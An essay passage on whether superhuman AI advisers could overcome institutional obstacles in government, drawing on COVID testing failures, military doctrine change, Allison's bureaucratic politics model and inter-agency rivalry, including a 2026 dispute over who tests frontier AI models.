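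Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two critics of British pandemic policy, complain in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025) that Hallett's Inquiry did not ask the deeper question of why the advisers had failed to challenge mistaken assumptions. An adviser that was always right would remove the need to ask, as long as ministers could tell that it was right.

### Would AI advisers have changed the outcome?

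In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said the CDC spoiled its own COVID-19 test and stopped everybody else from testing. He thinks a trusted AI adviser would have told the president to "Break the CDC's objections on this point." The official reviews support much of his account, but the president would have needed to overrule the FDA, which controlled which tests laboratories could use. The CDC's errors left the country without a working test, and its reassurances hid the shortage.

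Many of the failures were due to a lack of knowledge. A capable adviser with access to the laboratories' messages could have seen by 12 February that most of the laboratories couldn't test. It could have told them how to apply for authorization and told the FDA, two weeks before the agency accepted it, that the N3 component was unnecessary. It might have warned in January that a laboratory of two or three people could not develop a national test while borrowing staff.

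A lack of authority was less of an obstacle than it looks. HHS oversees both the CDC and the FDA, and the FDA used its existing powers to change its policy five days after receiving the laboratories' letter. A health secretary who understood the problem on 10 February could have pressed for the same change almost three weeks earlier. Shulman's counterfactual is most convincing here, because a leader had the power to act but didn't clearly understand the problem. Chu's laboratory would have needed more than this change, because the new policy covered only laboratories with the right certificate, which another agency controlled.

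FDA permission did not remove every obstacle to testing. In a survey by the HHS Office of Inspector General, 173 of the 226 test developers who answered a question about materials for checking their tests said these had been hard to obtain. An AI adviser could not have produced more patient samples, though it might have found a better way to share the few that existed. On 16 March the FDA let commercial manufacturers sell their tests before it had reviewed them, but few did, and the inspector general could not establish why. One developer explained that insurers would not pay for an unauthorized test. Authorization also brought some protection against lawsuits. A president who ordered the FDA to allow unauthorized tests would still have had to persuade insurers and change the liability rules.

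Officials also had reason to fear blame for acting too fast. The FDA let makers of antibody tests, which detect past infection, sell them without authorization under certain conditions. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market, and some proved unreliable. The protection Shulman expects from public AI advice would help an official who had accepted a known risk of some bad tests in return for earlier testing. But people who never had that choice can also be blamed. An early HHS summary blamed the research laboratory for the CDC's failed test. BuzzFeed News used internal documents to question that summary, and reported that Congress, CDC leaders and past administrations had neglected the agency's laboratories for decades.

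Shulman's other main example is vaccines. He thinks an adviser would have recommended spending at least ten times as much on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid manufacturers to produce vaccines before trials had finished. He thinks it would also have told the president which offices were delaying trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The president already wanted vaccines quickly, and the vaccine effort was run by an organization with its own money and staff. No comparable organization was in charge of testing in February, and the federal government had no plan to fill the gap when the CDC's kit failed.

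The dispute over airborne transmission would probably have changed most, because the outside scientists were contradicting other experts and health officials could reasonably doubt them. A superhuman adviser that officials already trusted could have settled the physics quickly. It would then have had to advise hospitals on respirators while protective equipment was scarce. It could have recommended opening windows at once and saving respirators for the most dangerous wards. But hospitals differed clearly in how well they followed even the existing guidance, according to an evidence paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Respirators also have to fit, so each hospital would have needed enough trained people to check the seal on every nurse who wore one.

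## Military doctrine changed from outside the services

The CDC learned within about a week that its COVID-19 test kits were faulty, because laboratories tried them and complained. Armed forces rarely learn so quickly whether their way of fighting works. An army can prepare for a war for thirty years without fighting it, and until that war comes, nobody can be sure. This makes it hard for outsiders to persuade the armed services, even when their advice is correct.

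Doctrine is a service's agreed way of fighting, set out in its official manuals. Gallo (2018), in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, counted five changes of doctrine in the US Army between 1945 and 2001, only one of them during a war. But a new manual changes little by itself. Suzanne Nielsen, an Army officer who taught at West Point, argues in the Strategic Studies Institute's *An Army Transformed* (2010) that an army can follow its doctrine only if its training, equipment, units and personnel policies fit it.

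Suppose an army's superhuman adviser recommends replacing most tank brigades with small units that each control hundreds of cheap drones, and the defence minister agrees. The army would have to buy different equipment, train soldiers for different jobs and choose different commanders. But most of its generals rose by commanding tanks, and generals like them sit on the boards that decide which colonels to promote. Real services also favour officers who practise their main way of fighting. According to War on the Rocks' *Helping the Leadership Lead*, pilots held 16 of the top 27 posts in the US Air Force but made up 19% of its officers.

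Officers can also have good reasons to hesitate. Nielsen imagines commanders who enjoyed the protection of the heavily armoured M1 Abrams tank in the 1991 Gulf War and don't want to trade it for lighter vehicles and less proven technology. If the new idea fails, their soldiers die. An AI adviser could simulate the next war far better than any staff, but the enemy will be trying to do something the simulation left out. The officers would have to trust the adviser with their soldiers' lives before any battle had shown it was right.

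### Who makes an army change

Political scientists disagree about who can overcome this resistance. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of Britain, France and Germany between the world wars, gives civilians the main role. Posen argued that armed services stagnate when left alone, because their members have a stake in the existing distribution of power and dislike uncertainty. When a foreign threat grows, civilian leaders intervene to force a change. They often lack military knowledge, so they get it from a rival service or from "mavericks", officers who dissent from their own service's views.

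Stephen Rosen (1991) argued in *Winning the Next War* that military innovation depends mainly on senior officers. In his account, respected leaders inside a service develop a new theory of victory, an explanation of how it will win the next war. They then create a promotion path so that officers who specialise in the new way of fighting can reach high rank. Mavericks usually fail because they lack the standing to do this, and civilians can speed up a change but can seldom start one that lasts. Even the quickest of Rosen's successful American cases, the Army's use of helicopters to move troops, took from 1944 to 1965, and carrier aviation took from 1918 to 1943.

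Posen's and Rosen's theories give opposite predictions for a superhuman adviser. If Posen is right, a minister would no longer need mavericks, because the adviser could supply better military knowledge than any dissenting colonel. If Rosen is right, the adviser would be like a maverick, and being correct would not give it standing in the service.

President Kennedy's attempt to prepare the Army for counterinsurgency, the fight against guerrillas who live among civilians, supports Rosen's argument. Kennedy made it a personal priority, but the Army hardly changed. Rosen explains that orders to innovate are often vague enough for officers to obey on paper, and that advising a foreign army did little for an officer's career. Similarly, Gallo found that the three doctrines for conventional war redefined how the Army would fight, while the two for other kinds of conflict changed its principles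 more than its practice. In the terms used for the wastewater case, the Army absorbed the first three and partly distorted the others.

Nielsen's Strategic Studies Institute study lists reasons civilian leaders struggle to direct military change: they have many other concerns, often lack expertise, and must put effort into keeping watch. They may also not know exactly what they want. An AI adviser could have helped Kennedy with some of these problems by writing precise orders and checking every month whether units were carrying them out. It could not have made promotion boards value the work, and in the United States boards of officers choose the majors and colonels from whom later presidents will pick their generals.

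Other scholars trace military change to political institutions, foreign rivals or a service's culture. Deborah Avant's *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994) compares how the British and American armies fought guerrillas, and attributes much of the difference to whether civilian power is united, as in a British cabinet, or divided, as between a president and Congress. An American service that dislikes an adviser's plan can seek support in Congress.

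In *Engaging the Enemy* (1993), Kimberly Zisk argues that Soviet officers watched changes in Western doctrine closely, especially those that affected their existing plans, and adjusted their own doctrine. An AI adviser that could show officers how a rival was about to defeat their plans might persuade them without any minister's help.

Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) examines what officers believe to be possible. When French politicians cut compulsory service to one year in 1928, officers planned for defence because they were convinced that such briefly trained soldiers could do nothing else. Officers with different beliefs might have found another use for the same soldiers. Kier's argument implies that officers who received an adviser's facts about a weapon would already have firm ideas about which soldiers could use it.

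*Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin 2017) describes a 2006 review in which Adam Grissom sorted research on military innovation into four schools, which emphasise civil-military relations, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, and culture. Grissom noticed that all four mainly explain change ordered from the top, and asked for more work on change that starts in the field. In the Spanish Civil War, for example, German troops fired 88-millimetre anti-aircraft guns at tanks. A German army review in 1937 rejected the gun for anti-tank use, but it later became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the Second World War.

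Griffin also cites Sergio Catignani's study of the British army in Afghanistan, which found that when units in the field solve a problem well enough by themselves, the army as a whole may see less need to learn from them. Soldiers with AI advisers in their vehicles could make such local improvements much more often, but headquarters might still never change a manual.

Grissom's schools are hard to rank because each was based on cases that suit it. Gallo concluded that civilian intervention was neither necessary nor sufficient for new doctrine, and that no single cause explained his cases. But he studied only the US Army and Marine Corps, while Posen's theory depends largely on Britain in the 1930s.

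### British air defence before 1940

In 1940 the Royal Air Force (RAF) defeated the German air force over southern England with fast fighters that ground controllers guided towards incoming bombers. Yet between the wars the RAF had preferred bombers. Hugh Trenchard, its head until 1930, believed bombing could cripple an enemy's industry and cause social upheaval. He argued against buying fighters even after he retired, according to *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation*, an article in The Strategy Bridge by the American officer Michael Trimble.

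Posen's explanation starts with the threat. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System* traces Britain's changing concern. In 1921 the cabinet minister Arthur Balfour warned that the RAF was too weak to stop a French air attack. Britain set up an air defence command in 1925, but the Treaty of Locarno eased the fear that same year, and interest revived only when Hitler rearmed Germany. Posen argues that the government then imposed a defensive strategy on the RAF with the help of Hugh Dowding, an officer outside the RAF's dominant group. Dowding took over the new Fighter Command in 1936.

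Thomas Inskip, a civilian, became Minister for Co-ordination of Defence in March 1936. He decided to buy more fighters than the RAF had asked for. He reasoned that Britain had only to "repulse a knock-out blow within the first few weeks" and could then wear Germany down through its command of the sea. Fighters were also cheaper and easier to build than bombers. The Cabinet approved his general policy for the defence programmes, subject to some comments, on 22 December 1937.

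Rosen replied that the RAF had been building its defences with its leaders' support since 1923. Later historians have mostly strengthened his case. Jordan's *The Air Defence of Great Britain* draws on John Ferris and others to argue that air defence was a constant feature of British air power. Much of it dated from the First World War. At the end of that war, Britain's home defences included sixteen fighter squadrons, 480 anti-aircraft guns and 706 searchlights under centralised control.

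The Germans had an early technical lead in radar but, as Nielsen's Strategic Studies Institute study recounts, used it mainly to replace human lookouts. The British fed radar reports into a network that could direct fighters. A government committee under the scientist Henry Tizard backed Robert Watson-Watt's radar research, and Tizard also had RAF pilots at Biggin Hill practise interceptions before the radar stations were ready. Through this practice, the pilots saw that the method worked and helped to improve it.

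Posen and Rosen seem to me to explain different parts of the result. Inskip could not have bought a working control network in 1937 if the RAF had not spent years developing one, and the RAF on its own would probably have bought fewer fighters.

Inskip could buy fighters without the Air Staff's agreement, but good evidence from outside had less effect when the person presenting it controlled no money. Winston Churchill, then a member of Parliament without a government post, kept challenging the Air Staff about Germany's air strength. In March 1937 the Cabinet Secretary, Maurice Hankey, wrote a note on whether ministers should continue the correspondence. He remarked that the two sides disagreed less about the figures than about what to deduce from them. The note is published in Churchill Archives Centre's *Government and Civil Service reaction to Churchill’s interventions on rearmament*.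 Churchill kept making the same deductions, and the Air Staff kept giving substantially the same answer. A superhuman adviser would have drawn better conclusions than either, but the Air Staff could still have sent it the usual reply.

### The missile committee of 1954

The American ballistic missile programme is a closer parallel to a case in which an adviser's advice is better than the service's own. In the early 1950s the US Air Force planned to fight a nuclear war with bombers. It had cancelled its first intercontinental missile project in 1947 and revived the idea in 1951 as Atlas, but had given it little money.

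Edmund Beard's *Developing the ICBM* (1976) blames much of the delay on the Air Force's attachment to bombers. Sceptics also had technical reasons to doubt the missile. Atomic warheads were so heavy that it would have had to be enormous, and the Air Force wanted it to land within 1,500 feet of a target thousands of miles away.

In late 1953 Trevor Gardner, a civilian who managed research for the Secretary of the Air Force, asked a committee of scientists chaired by the mathematician John von Neumann to review the missile programme. The members knew that hydrogen bombs would soon make warheads lighter and much more powerful, so a missile could miss by a few miles and still destroy a city. In February 1954 they reported that the country could have such a missile within six to eight years if the Air Force relaxed its accuracy requirement and gave the work to a new organization with unusual freedom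 from routine controls.

The Air Force opened that organization, the Western Development Division, in California in July 1954 under Brigadier General Bernard Schriever, who had flown bombers in the Second World War. General Thomas White, the second most senior officer in the Air Force, told reluctant staff officers that missiles were here to stay. Schriever still had to send his plans through dozens of offices for approval. In September 1955 President Eisenhower gave the missile the highest national priority, and later that year the Pentagon shortened the approval process and gave the programme a separate budget. The first Atlas missiles went on alert in 1959.

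Both theories explain part of this case. A civilian called in outside experts soon after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon, as Posen would expect, but the programme also needed Schriever and White, whom other officers respected. The committee's most useful advice may have been to avoid leaving the missile to an office that built aircraft, which made someone responsible for carrying out the recommendation.

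The Air Force also kept its bombers. Congress and the president paid for missiles in addition to them, so commanders did not have to close their own units to make room. In the invented army, by contrast, the adviser has told the minister to replace most of the tank generals' brigades. The missile case is a single success, so it doesn't show how often outside committees succeed.

### Orders to adopt AI in 2025 and 2026

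Armed forces are now being ordered to adopt AI, though the systems are far from superhuman military advisers. On 30 April 2025 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed the Army to put AI-driven command and control into its theatre, corps and division headquarters by 2027. That August the Pentagon had its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office report to the official in charge of research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. A strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026 named seven leading projects and required each to have a single responsible leader.

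These steps make parts of the department responsible for AI, but they do not show how soldiers use it. Some warnings have come from inside the services. In September 2025 an internal Army memo called a prototype battlefield command network "very high risk" because the Army could not control who saw which data or verify that the software was secure. Army leaders said afterwards that they had dealt with the problems.

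Rosen would look for changes in careers, and the Army has begun to make some. In June 2025 it commissioned four technology executives, from companies including Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, as part-time lieutenant colonels in the reserve. They brought expertise that few officers have, but no record of command. The career field for AI officers that the Army announced in December 2025 could matter more, because it lets serving officers specialise. It may take fifteen years to find out whether any of them become generals. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that the Pentagon had not yet defined who belonged to its AI workforce.

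Britain asked outsiders to review the whole of its defence. George Robertson, a former defence secretary, led the Strategic Defence Review of 2025 with a retired general, Richard Barrons, and the foreign policy expert Fiona Hill. The government accepted all 62 recommendations within a day of publication, before it had settled what to cut to pay for them. One was to build a "digital targeting web" that would use AI and shared data to connect sensors with weapons. The government promised £1 billion for it and a working version in 2027. It also promised to publish an investment plan by the autumn of 2025 showing how it would pay for its defence programmes, but it missed that date.

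### When officers would sponsor a machine's doctrine

An AI adviser has some advantages over a human maverick, because it has no career to advance and no old quarrels with the generals, and it can let one of them sign its proposal. Rosen describes how Billy Mitchell, the American officer who campaigned publicly for air power in the 1920s, hardened resistance to his own ideas. The AI could instead make its case privately to the officer most likely to accept it, and run war games in which that officer could try to beat the new doctrine. The US Navy used war games in the 1920s to explore what aircraft carriers might do before it had many of them.

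The sponsor would need to be senior and respected for success in the old way of fighting. In the invented army, that means a tank general, perhaps one who has lost a few exercises to drones. The minister would have to fund the first drone units with new money for long enough that officers could risk a posting there. Civilian leaders can do that on their own, as Inskip did with fighters.

An AI adviser might write the new manual in an afternoon, but a lieutenant who joins a drone unit this year will need more than twenty years to become a general. A service can shorten the wait by retraining officers who already have rank. Admiral William Moffett, who led American naval aviation in the 1920s, used a short course to qualify established officers as aviation observers, and he took it himself. Tank colonels could learn to command drones in the same way and bring their standing to the drone units.

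Someone must also coordinate changes in doctrine, training and equipment. After Vietnam, the US Army gave that task to a single Training and Doctrine Command. In Nielsen's account, uniformed leaders there made these changes together over most of two decades. AI staff could speed up the planning a great deal, but soldiers would still have to practise, and the command would need to survive several changes of minister.

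A plan designed to win a sponsor will probably keep more tanks than the AI adviser thinks useful. If war is twenty years away, the army can retire the extra tanks as drone officers gain rank. If war is three years away, the army will fight with most of its money still in tank brigades, and the minister would have to decide now whether to overrule the generals and lose their help.

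## Bargaining among officials

Ministers have to bargain with generals whose help they need, and they also bargain with one another. Allison's Model III, the governmental politics model, explains government action as the result of such bargaining. If the model is right, officials will bargain over an AI's recommendation, even a correct one, as they would over any other proposal.

### How the bargaining works

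The players are people in particular jobs. For American foreign policy in the 1960s, Allison listed the president, the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury, the head of the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) and the president's national security adviser. Their assistants, lower officials, influential members of Congress and journalists also take part. Each job brings powers and duties, and the duties can conflict. A secretary of state advises the president on foreign policy as a whole, but he also has to defend the diplomats under him, and giving way to the defense secretary strains their loyalty.

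Officials' stakes include their idea of the national interest, their organization's interests, programs they have backed and their own careers. Their power comes partly from formal authority, expertise and allies, and partly from a reputation for getting results. Losing a fight damages that reputation, so they choose issues they expect to win. A minister might therefore agree with a superhuman adviser's recommendation but leave somebody else to fight for it.

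Issues reach officials through regular channels. The American government buys weapons through its annual budget, while a draft instruction to an embassy circulates among the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House for approval. The channel determines who takes part, when they can object and which department carries out the decision.

Hundreds of issues compete for a senior official's attention, so he deals with whatever is due that day. An official who hesitates loses his chance to influence the decision, and officials who sound certain overpower those who don't. This could put a minister at a disadvantage if his honest AI adviser reports its doubts along with its recommendation.

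Sometimes one side wins outright, but more often the participants push for different things and the government does something none of them proposed. A leader who wants broad support may also have to keep a decision vague, because people agree to slightly different things for different reasons. The officials carrying it out then lack clear orders, and anyone who dislikes the decision can use the vagueness to delay it.

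### The blockade of Cuba

In Allison's account of the missile crisis, Kennedy had narrowed his own choices before he knew about the missiles. Republicans campaigning for Congress in 1962 accused him of doing nothing about Soviet arms in Cuba. In September he answered that there was no evidence of offensive missiles there, and promised to act if any appeared. Most of the Republicans had not intended the effect this promise had on American policy.

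The politics also affected what reached the president. John McCone, the head of the CIA, told Kennedy on 22 August that he suspected the Soviets of preparing to send missiles. McCone then left for his honeymoon in France, and on four days in September he telegraphed his deputy about the danger. The deputy knew Kennedy had been sceptical and was reluctant to circulate the telegrams outside the CIA. Meanwhile, the government's intelligence board unanimously approved an estimate that did not endorse McCone's suspicion.

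Kennedy's advisers saw different problems in the spy plane's photographs. McNamara, the defense secretary, first argued that it made no great difference whether a missile came from Cuba or the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs saw an opportunity to get rid of Castro. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, feared that a surprise attack would make the president another Tojo, the Japanese prime minister at the time of Pearl Harbor. The president had staked his credibility on a public warning against such missiles, and at first he wanted to bomb them.

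McNamara saw that the president would not accept inaction, and offered a blockade as the next best thing. On Wednesday, Kennedy flew to Connecticut for a campaign event to avoid alerting the Soviets, and left his brother informally in charge of the discussion. By the time the president returned that evening, the advisers he trusted most, McNamara, Robert Kennedy and his aide Theodore Sorensen, had all come out against the air strike. Its supporters included the Joint Chiefs, McCone and the former secretary of state Dean Acheson. Allison judged that Kennedy was influenced more by who supported the strike than by their arguments for it. The Air Force's estimate that a small strike might miss some missiles also helped the blockade's supporters.

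None of the opening positions Allison describes favored a blockade. He called his reconstruction tentative because participants in such bargaining remember only their own parts and documents rarely record it.

### Where officials stand and where they sit

Model III's best-known proposition is that where officials stand depends on where they sit. In its strong form, an official's post determines which policy he prefers. In its weak form, the post shapes what he notices and knows, but he may still agree with somebody in a rival department. Allison came close to the strong form for budgets and weapons purchases, where he thought an official's post very reliably predicted his views. For other issues, he added that people bring "baggage" to a job, such as old commitments and debts.

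His example was the B-36, a long-range bomber that the US Air Force wanted in the late 1940s. As everyone expected, an admiral testified that the plane was a bad gamble under any theory of war, and the Air Force secretary claimed that it could take off from America with an atomic bomb and destroy targets that ground armies might need years to reach.

Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon and on the White House staff, explained such quarrels in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, which Brookings published in 1974. He argued that the dominant group in an agency has a settled view of the agency's central mission and the skills and equipment it requires. He called this the agency's "essence". Officials fight hardest to protect this essence and care much less about their other duties. Many career officials sincerely believe that the country depends on the health of their agency,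 so their behavior need not be cynical.

Halperin's idea helps predict which parts of a superhuman adviser's plan officials will resist. In the wastewater case, the environment ministry might put up with collecting an extra bottle at each sewage works, because it is a minor chore. But the ministry would probably fight a proposal that health officials take over the inspections, even if the change saved it money.

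### Presidents can choose the players

The quarrel over the B-36 bomber also shows the limits of such resistance. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Revolt of the Admirals*, it grew into a dispute over the Navy's missions. President Truman removed Admiral Louis Denfeld, the Navy's senior officer, after Denfeld contradicted his civilian superiors in testimony to Congress.

Krasner's *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) bases a general objection on this kind of power. Presidents appoint and can dismiss department heads, who usually share their values, and they choose whom to listen to. Robert Kennedy's post did not entitle him to a part in the missile crisis, but the president, his brother, wanted him there. On 27 October, after a missile shot down an American plane over Cuba, the president vetoed his advisers' decision to bomb the site that fired it.

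The advisers' positions often didn't follow from their jobs. Kennedy's defense secretary was among the least warlike, and Acheson had no department to defend. In 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defense was pressing for diplomacy over Vietnam while the secretary of state defended the military. Krasner thought culture and values explained these positions better than jobs did. He also doubted that the Air Force's estimate had led Kennedy to choose a blockade. Military estimates had misled Kennedy before, at the Bay of Pigs, and he could not be sure that the photographs showed every missile.

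Krasner argued that agencies set policy by themselves only when the president isn't paying attention. He worried that Model III gave leaders an excuse for their failures, since voters can hardly punish a president for what a bureaucracy did outside the president's control.

A superhuman adviser would strengthen Krasner's argument, because it could watch thousands of issues for a president and point out the few where an agency was drifting away from the president's wishes. But Krasner conceded that Allison was more convincing about carrying out decisions than about making them. Kennedy gave the blockade almost all his time and still could not fully control it. In one of Krasner's examples, the Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to surface while Kennedy and his advisers knew of no contact with Soviet ships.

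### Testing the proposition

Schub (2022), in *Informing the Leader*, tested both forms of the proposition on 61 occasions from the Eisenhower to the Carter presidency when an American president considered using force. He drew 5,404 statements by 176 people from memos to the president and meetings the president attended. A program trained on 475 hand-sorted passages separated remarks about an adversary's politics from remarks about its military, and it classified 88% of passages correctly in checks. Schub measured uncertainty by counting words such as "possibility", and judged by hand how aggressive each recommended policy was.

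State Department officials talked more about the adversary's politics than other advisers did, and they expressed more uncertainty. But they were as likely as civilian Defense Department officials to recommend the more aggressive policy. Schub concluded that "what you know depends on where you sit." The findings supported this weak form of the proposition, but not the strong form, in which an official's department determines the policy they recommend.

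The strong form may be hard to find in crises, because the president is watching. Robert Art, a political scientist who criticised Model III in 1973, expected officials to get their way mainly on "institutional bread and butter issues", such as budgets, when neither the president nor Congress cared much. Even there, he thought success would depend on an agency's allies in Congress and the president's determination.

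Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, looked for the effect on exactly that ground. The US Navy has three rival branches, which fly aircraft, sail submarines or sail surface ships, and its chief comes from one of them. Participants and scholars had long believed that chiefs favoured their own branch. Rhodes used statistical models of roughly this form:

branch's share of resources = a + b × aviator + c × submariner + d × war + e × year

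Here "aviator" is 1 in years when a pilot headed the Navy and 0 otherwise, and "submariner" and "war" are coded the same way. If chiefs favoured their own branch, b should be positive when the share is the part of the purchasing budget spent on aircraft. Rhodes found no significant effect in the budgets for 1956 to 1988. He also found no consistent favouritism in the tonnage of new ships or the make-up of the fleet. The one oddity was that the Navy built fewer surface warships under submariners without building more submarines.

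Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer who headed the Navy in the early 1970s, claimed in his memoirs to have corrected his predecessors' bias towards aviation. Aircraft received 34.5% of the purchasing budget under him and 35.5% under the previous three chiefs, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Only about ten men headed the Navy in those years, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Civilian leaders sometimes chose moderates as chiefs, which would hide favouritism and also support Krasner's argument. The branches may also have settled their shares in a truce of the kind Nelson and Winter described, leaving a new chief little to give away.

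Rhodes thought that ideas explained the Navy's choices better than interests did. The most important ideas came from Alfred Thayer Mahan, a naval officer whose writings taught generations of sailors to build fleets for decisive battles. This suggests that a superhuman adviser could influence such choices by supplying ideas, though older ideas may be slow to give way. During the Cold War, officers were still applying the lessons of a book Mahan had published in 1890.

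Model III has survived criticism. *Allison and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Smith 1980) reviewed it, and Hoyt (2000) expected the new edition of *Essence of Decision* to revive interest in it after several prominent critiques. The evidence best fits a modest version of the model, in which officials' jobs strongly affect what they know and may affect what they want, especially when money or their central mission is at stake and the leader's attention is elsewhere.

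### When every player has a superhuman adviser

In the wastewater case, suppose the health minister and the environment minister each have a superhuman adviser that is honest with its own minister and pursues that minister's aims.

The advisers would end the disputes that come from ignorance. Suppose a year of sampling would cost the health ministry £3 million in laboratory work and the environment ministry £4 million in inspectors' time. The health minister would sacrifice up to £9 million of other spending for the programme, but the environment minister, who would get little credit for it, would sacrifice only up to £1 million. The health ministry therefore has to pay the environment ministry to take part, and any payment between £3 million and £6 million leaves both ministers better off than having no programme.

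Without advisers, the environment ministry might believe that the extra bottles would cost it £8 million. It would then demand at least £7 million, more than the health minister would pay, and the programme would fail because of a mistake about inspectors' working hours. Two good advisers would both estimate the cost at £4 million, making a deal possible. If Schub's finding holds outside crises, many disputes between departments may arise partly from such mistakes.

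The ministers would still disagree about the payment. The health minister's adviser would suggest offering just over £3 million, and the environment minister's would suggest asking for just under £6 million. Economic theory gives some reason to expect a quick settlement. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed two bargainers who take turns making offers, know each other's stakes and lose by waiting. They agree at once, and if each round of delay shrinks the gain by a factor δ, the one who makes the first offer gets

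1 / (1 + δ)

of it. Here the gain from a deal is £3 million. If each round of delay destroys a tenth of it, δ is 0.9 and the first to offer gets about 53%. The payment would be roughly £4.4 million if the health minister spoke first and £4.6 million if the environment minister did.

Ministers can break Rubinstein's assumptions by limiting their own freedom to retreat, and better advice may help them do it. Allison noticed that officials use much the same tactics on one another as governments do in international bargaining, and this tactic is one of the best known. The environment minister could publicly promise the inspectors' union never to accept less than £5 million, while the health minister's adviser might suggest getting the cabinet to cap the payment at £4 million. Either move alone could win a better price, but together they rule out a deal. A good adviser would warn of that danger,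 though a minister who expects to change jobs within a year might take the risk.

Some responsibilities are harder to divide than money, such as the duty to take a laboratory's call about an unknown organism. Two ministers' AI advisers might agree that one alarm in five will be false. Both ministers would understand the risk correctly, but each would still prefer that the other bear it.

Superhuman advisers could also make agreement harder by removing the vagueness that leaders use to win support. Two ministers might once have signed a promise to "share responsibility for alerts". If each minister's adviser quickly explains how the promise could hurt that minister, neither may sign.

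On the last day before the budget closes, the ministers might settle on a payment of £4.5 million and a joint committee that meets every second Tuesday to handle alerts. Neither adviser would have recommended this to a government that acted as a single decision-maker, because if an organism were found the day after a meeting, the committee would not decide whether to warn hospitals until thirteen days later. The prime minister's adviser would notice this delay immediately. The prime minister could order the health minister to take the calls, but might need that minister's support on something else that week.

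## Expert advice as ammunition between agencies

In the wastewater bargain, the environment ministry would let its inspectors fill the extra bottles if the health ministry paid enough. Some agencies turn down such offers because they care more about controlling a task than about the money.

Turf is the tasks, powers and money that an agency regards as its own. The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials try to get the largest budget they can. The political scientist James Q. Wilson disagreed in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He thought that agency heads often care more about autonomy, which means having a task that no other agency claims and that outsiders rarely interfere with. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades because he feared that drug cases would corrupt his agents, even though the work would have brought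 him more agents and money. Among other things, Wilson advised agency heads to fight any organization that tries to do their agency's job and to be wary of joint ventures.

When a superhuman adviser recommends a programme that several agencies must share, an agency that wants money will join if the payment is large enough. An agency that wants autonomy may refuse the money if it must also accept a rival's officials.

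Two agencies that claim the same task usually can't order each other to stop, so each tries to persuade someone above both. Expert advice helps because a president finds it harder to overrule a finding than a preference. An agency can pick an expert who is likely to agree with it, and it can also pick the question. A toxicologist who is asked how many people a chemical could harm will give a much larger number than one who is asked how many it probably will harm, and both can be right. When the answer is mixed, the agency can release the part that helps its case and keep the rest secret. If a rival has a better answer, the agency can argue that the rival shouldn't be giving one because it lacks the legal power, the data or the security clearance.

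### Counting Soviet missiles

American intelligence agencies fought in most of these ways in the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. The CIA, the State Department and the armed services had to forecast how many such missiles would follow in joint reports called National Intelligence Estimates, in which an agency could record its dissent. In 1958 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles ready by 1961 or 1962.

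By August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a number, so that month's estimate, NIE 11-8-60, contained three forecasts of how many Soviet missiles would be on launchers:

| Forecast by | mid-1961 | mid-1962 | mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 450 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 270 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 125 | 200 |

The Air Force ran America's long-range bombers and land-based missiles, and a large Soviet force was the best argument for buying more of both. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for the same budget. The Navy's new missile, Polaris, travelled on submarines that the Soviets would struggle to find, so the case for it depended much less on how many missiles the Soviets had.

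The agencies also argued over which question the estimates should answer. Earlier estimates described how many missiles Soviet industry could build. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the newest one described how many the Soviet Union probably would build, which was a smaller number. Senator Stuart Symington, who had been the first Air Force secretary, accused the administration of adjusting the intelligence to suit the budget. That month General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers, said in a speech that about 300 Soviet missiles could destroy nearly all American nuclear forces in half an hour. President Eisenhower had photographs from secret U-2 flights that gave him reason to doubt the alarm, but he could not publish them.

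Satellite photographs settled the matter. The first usable ones arrived in August 1960, and by September 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Historians now think the true number was about four. Even the Army and Navy had forecast at least twice the new estimate, so self-interest can't explain the whole error. All the agencies were guessing about a vast country they had barely photographed.

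In January 1961, shortly before leaving office, Eisenhower also created a national centre for interpreting such photographs. The CIA and the Defense Department had argued over who should run it, and he gave it to the CIA.

A superhuman adviser in 1960 would have lacked the same photographs. It might have learned more from the few that existed, but an honest answer would probably have been a wide range, perhaps from 5 missiles to 150. The Air Force could then have accurately quoted the 150 and the Army the 5.

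### Who should test AI models?

In 2026, American agencies fought over the right to assess AI itself. Most of the events are on the public record, but nearly everything known about motives comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

The Commerce Department already had a small unit that tested frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers let CAISI test new models under voluntary agreements, and it published some of its findings. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding software flaws that only trusted partners should have it. Intelligence officials and those responsible for bank security now had their own reasons to care who tested such models.

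In May, the Washington Post's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) reported that the administration was sharply split, and one person described a "knife fight". According to the Post's report, as quoted in MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed a large centre for evaluating models under the director of national intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies. Commerce officials opposed it. The Post's account of the plan came from two people who asked for anonymity because it was not yet public.

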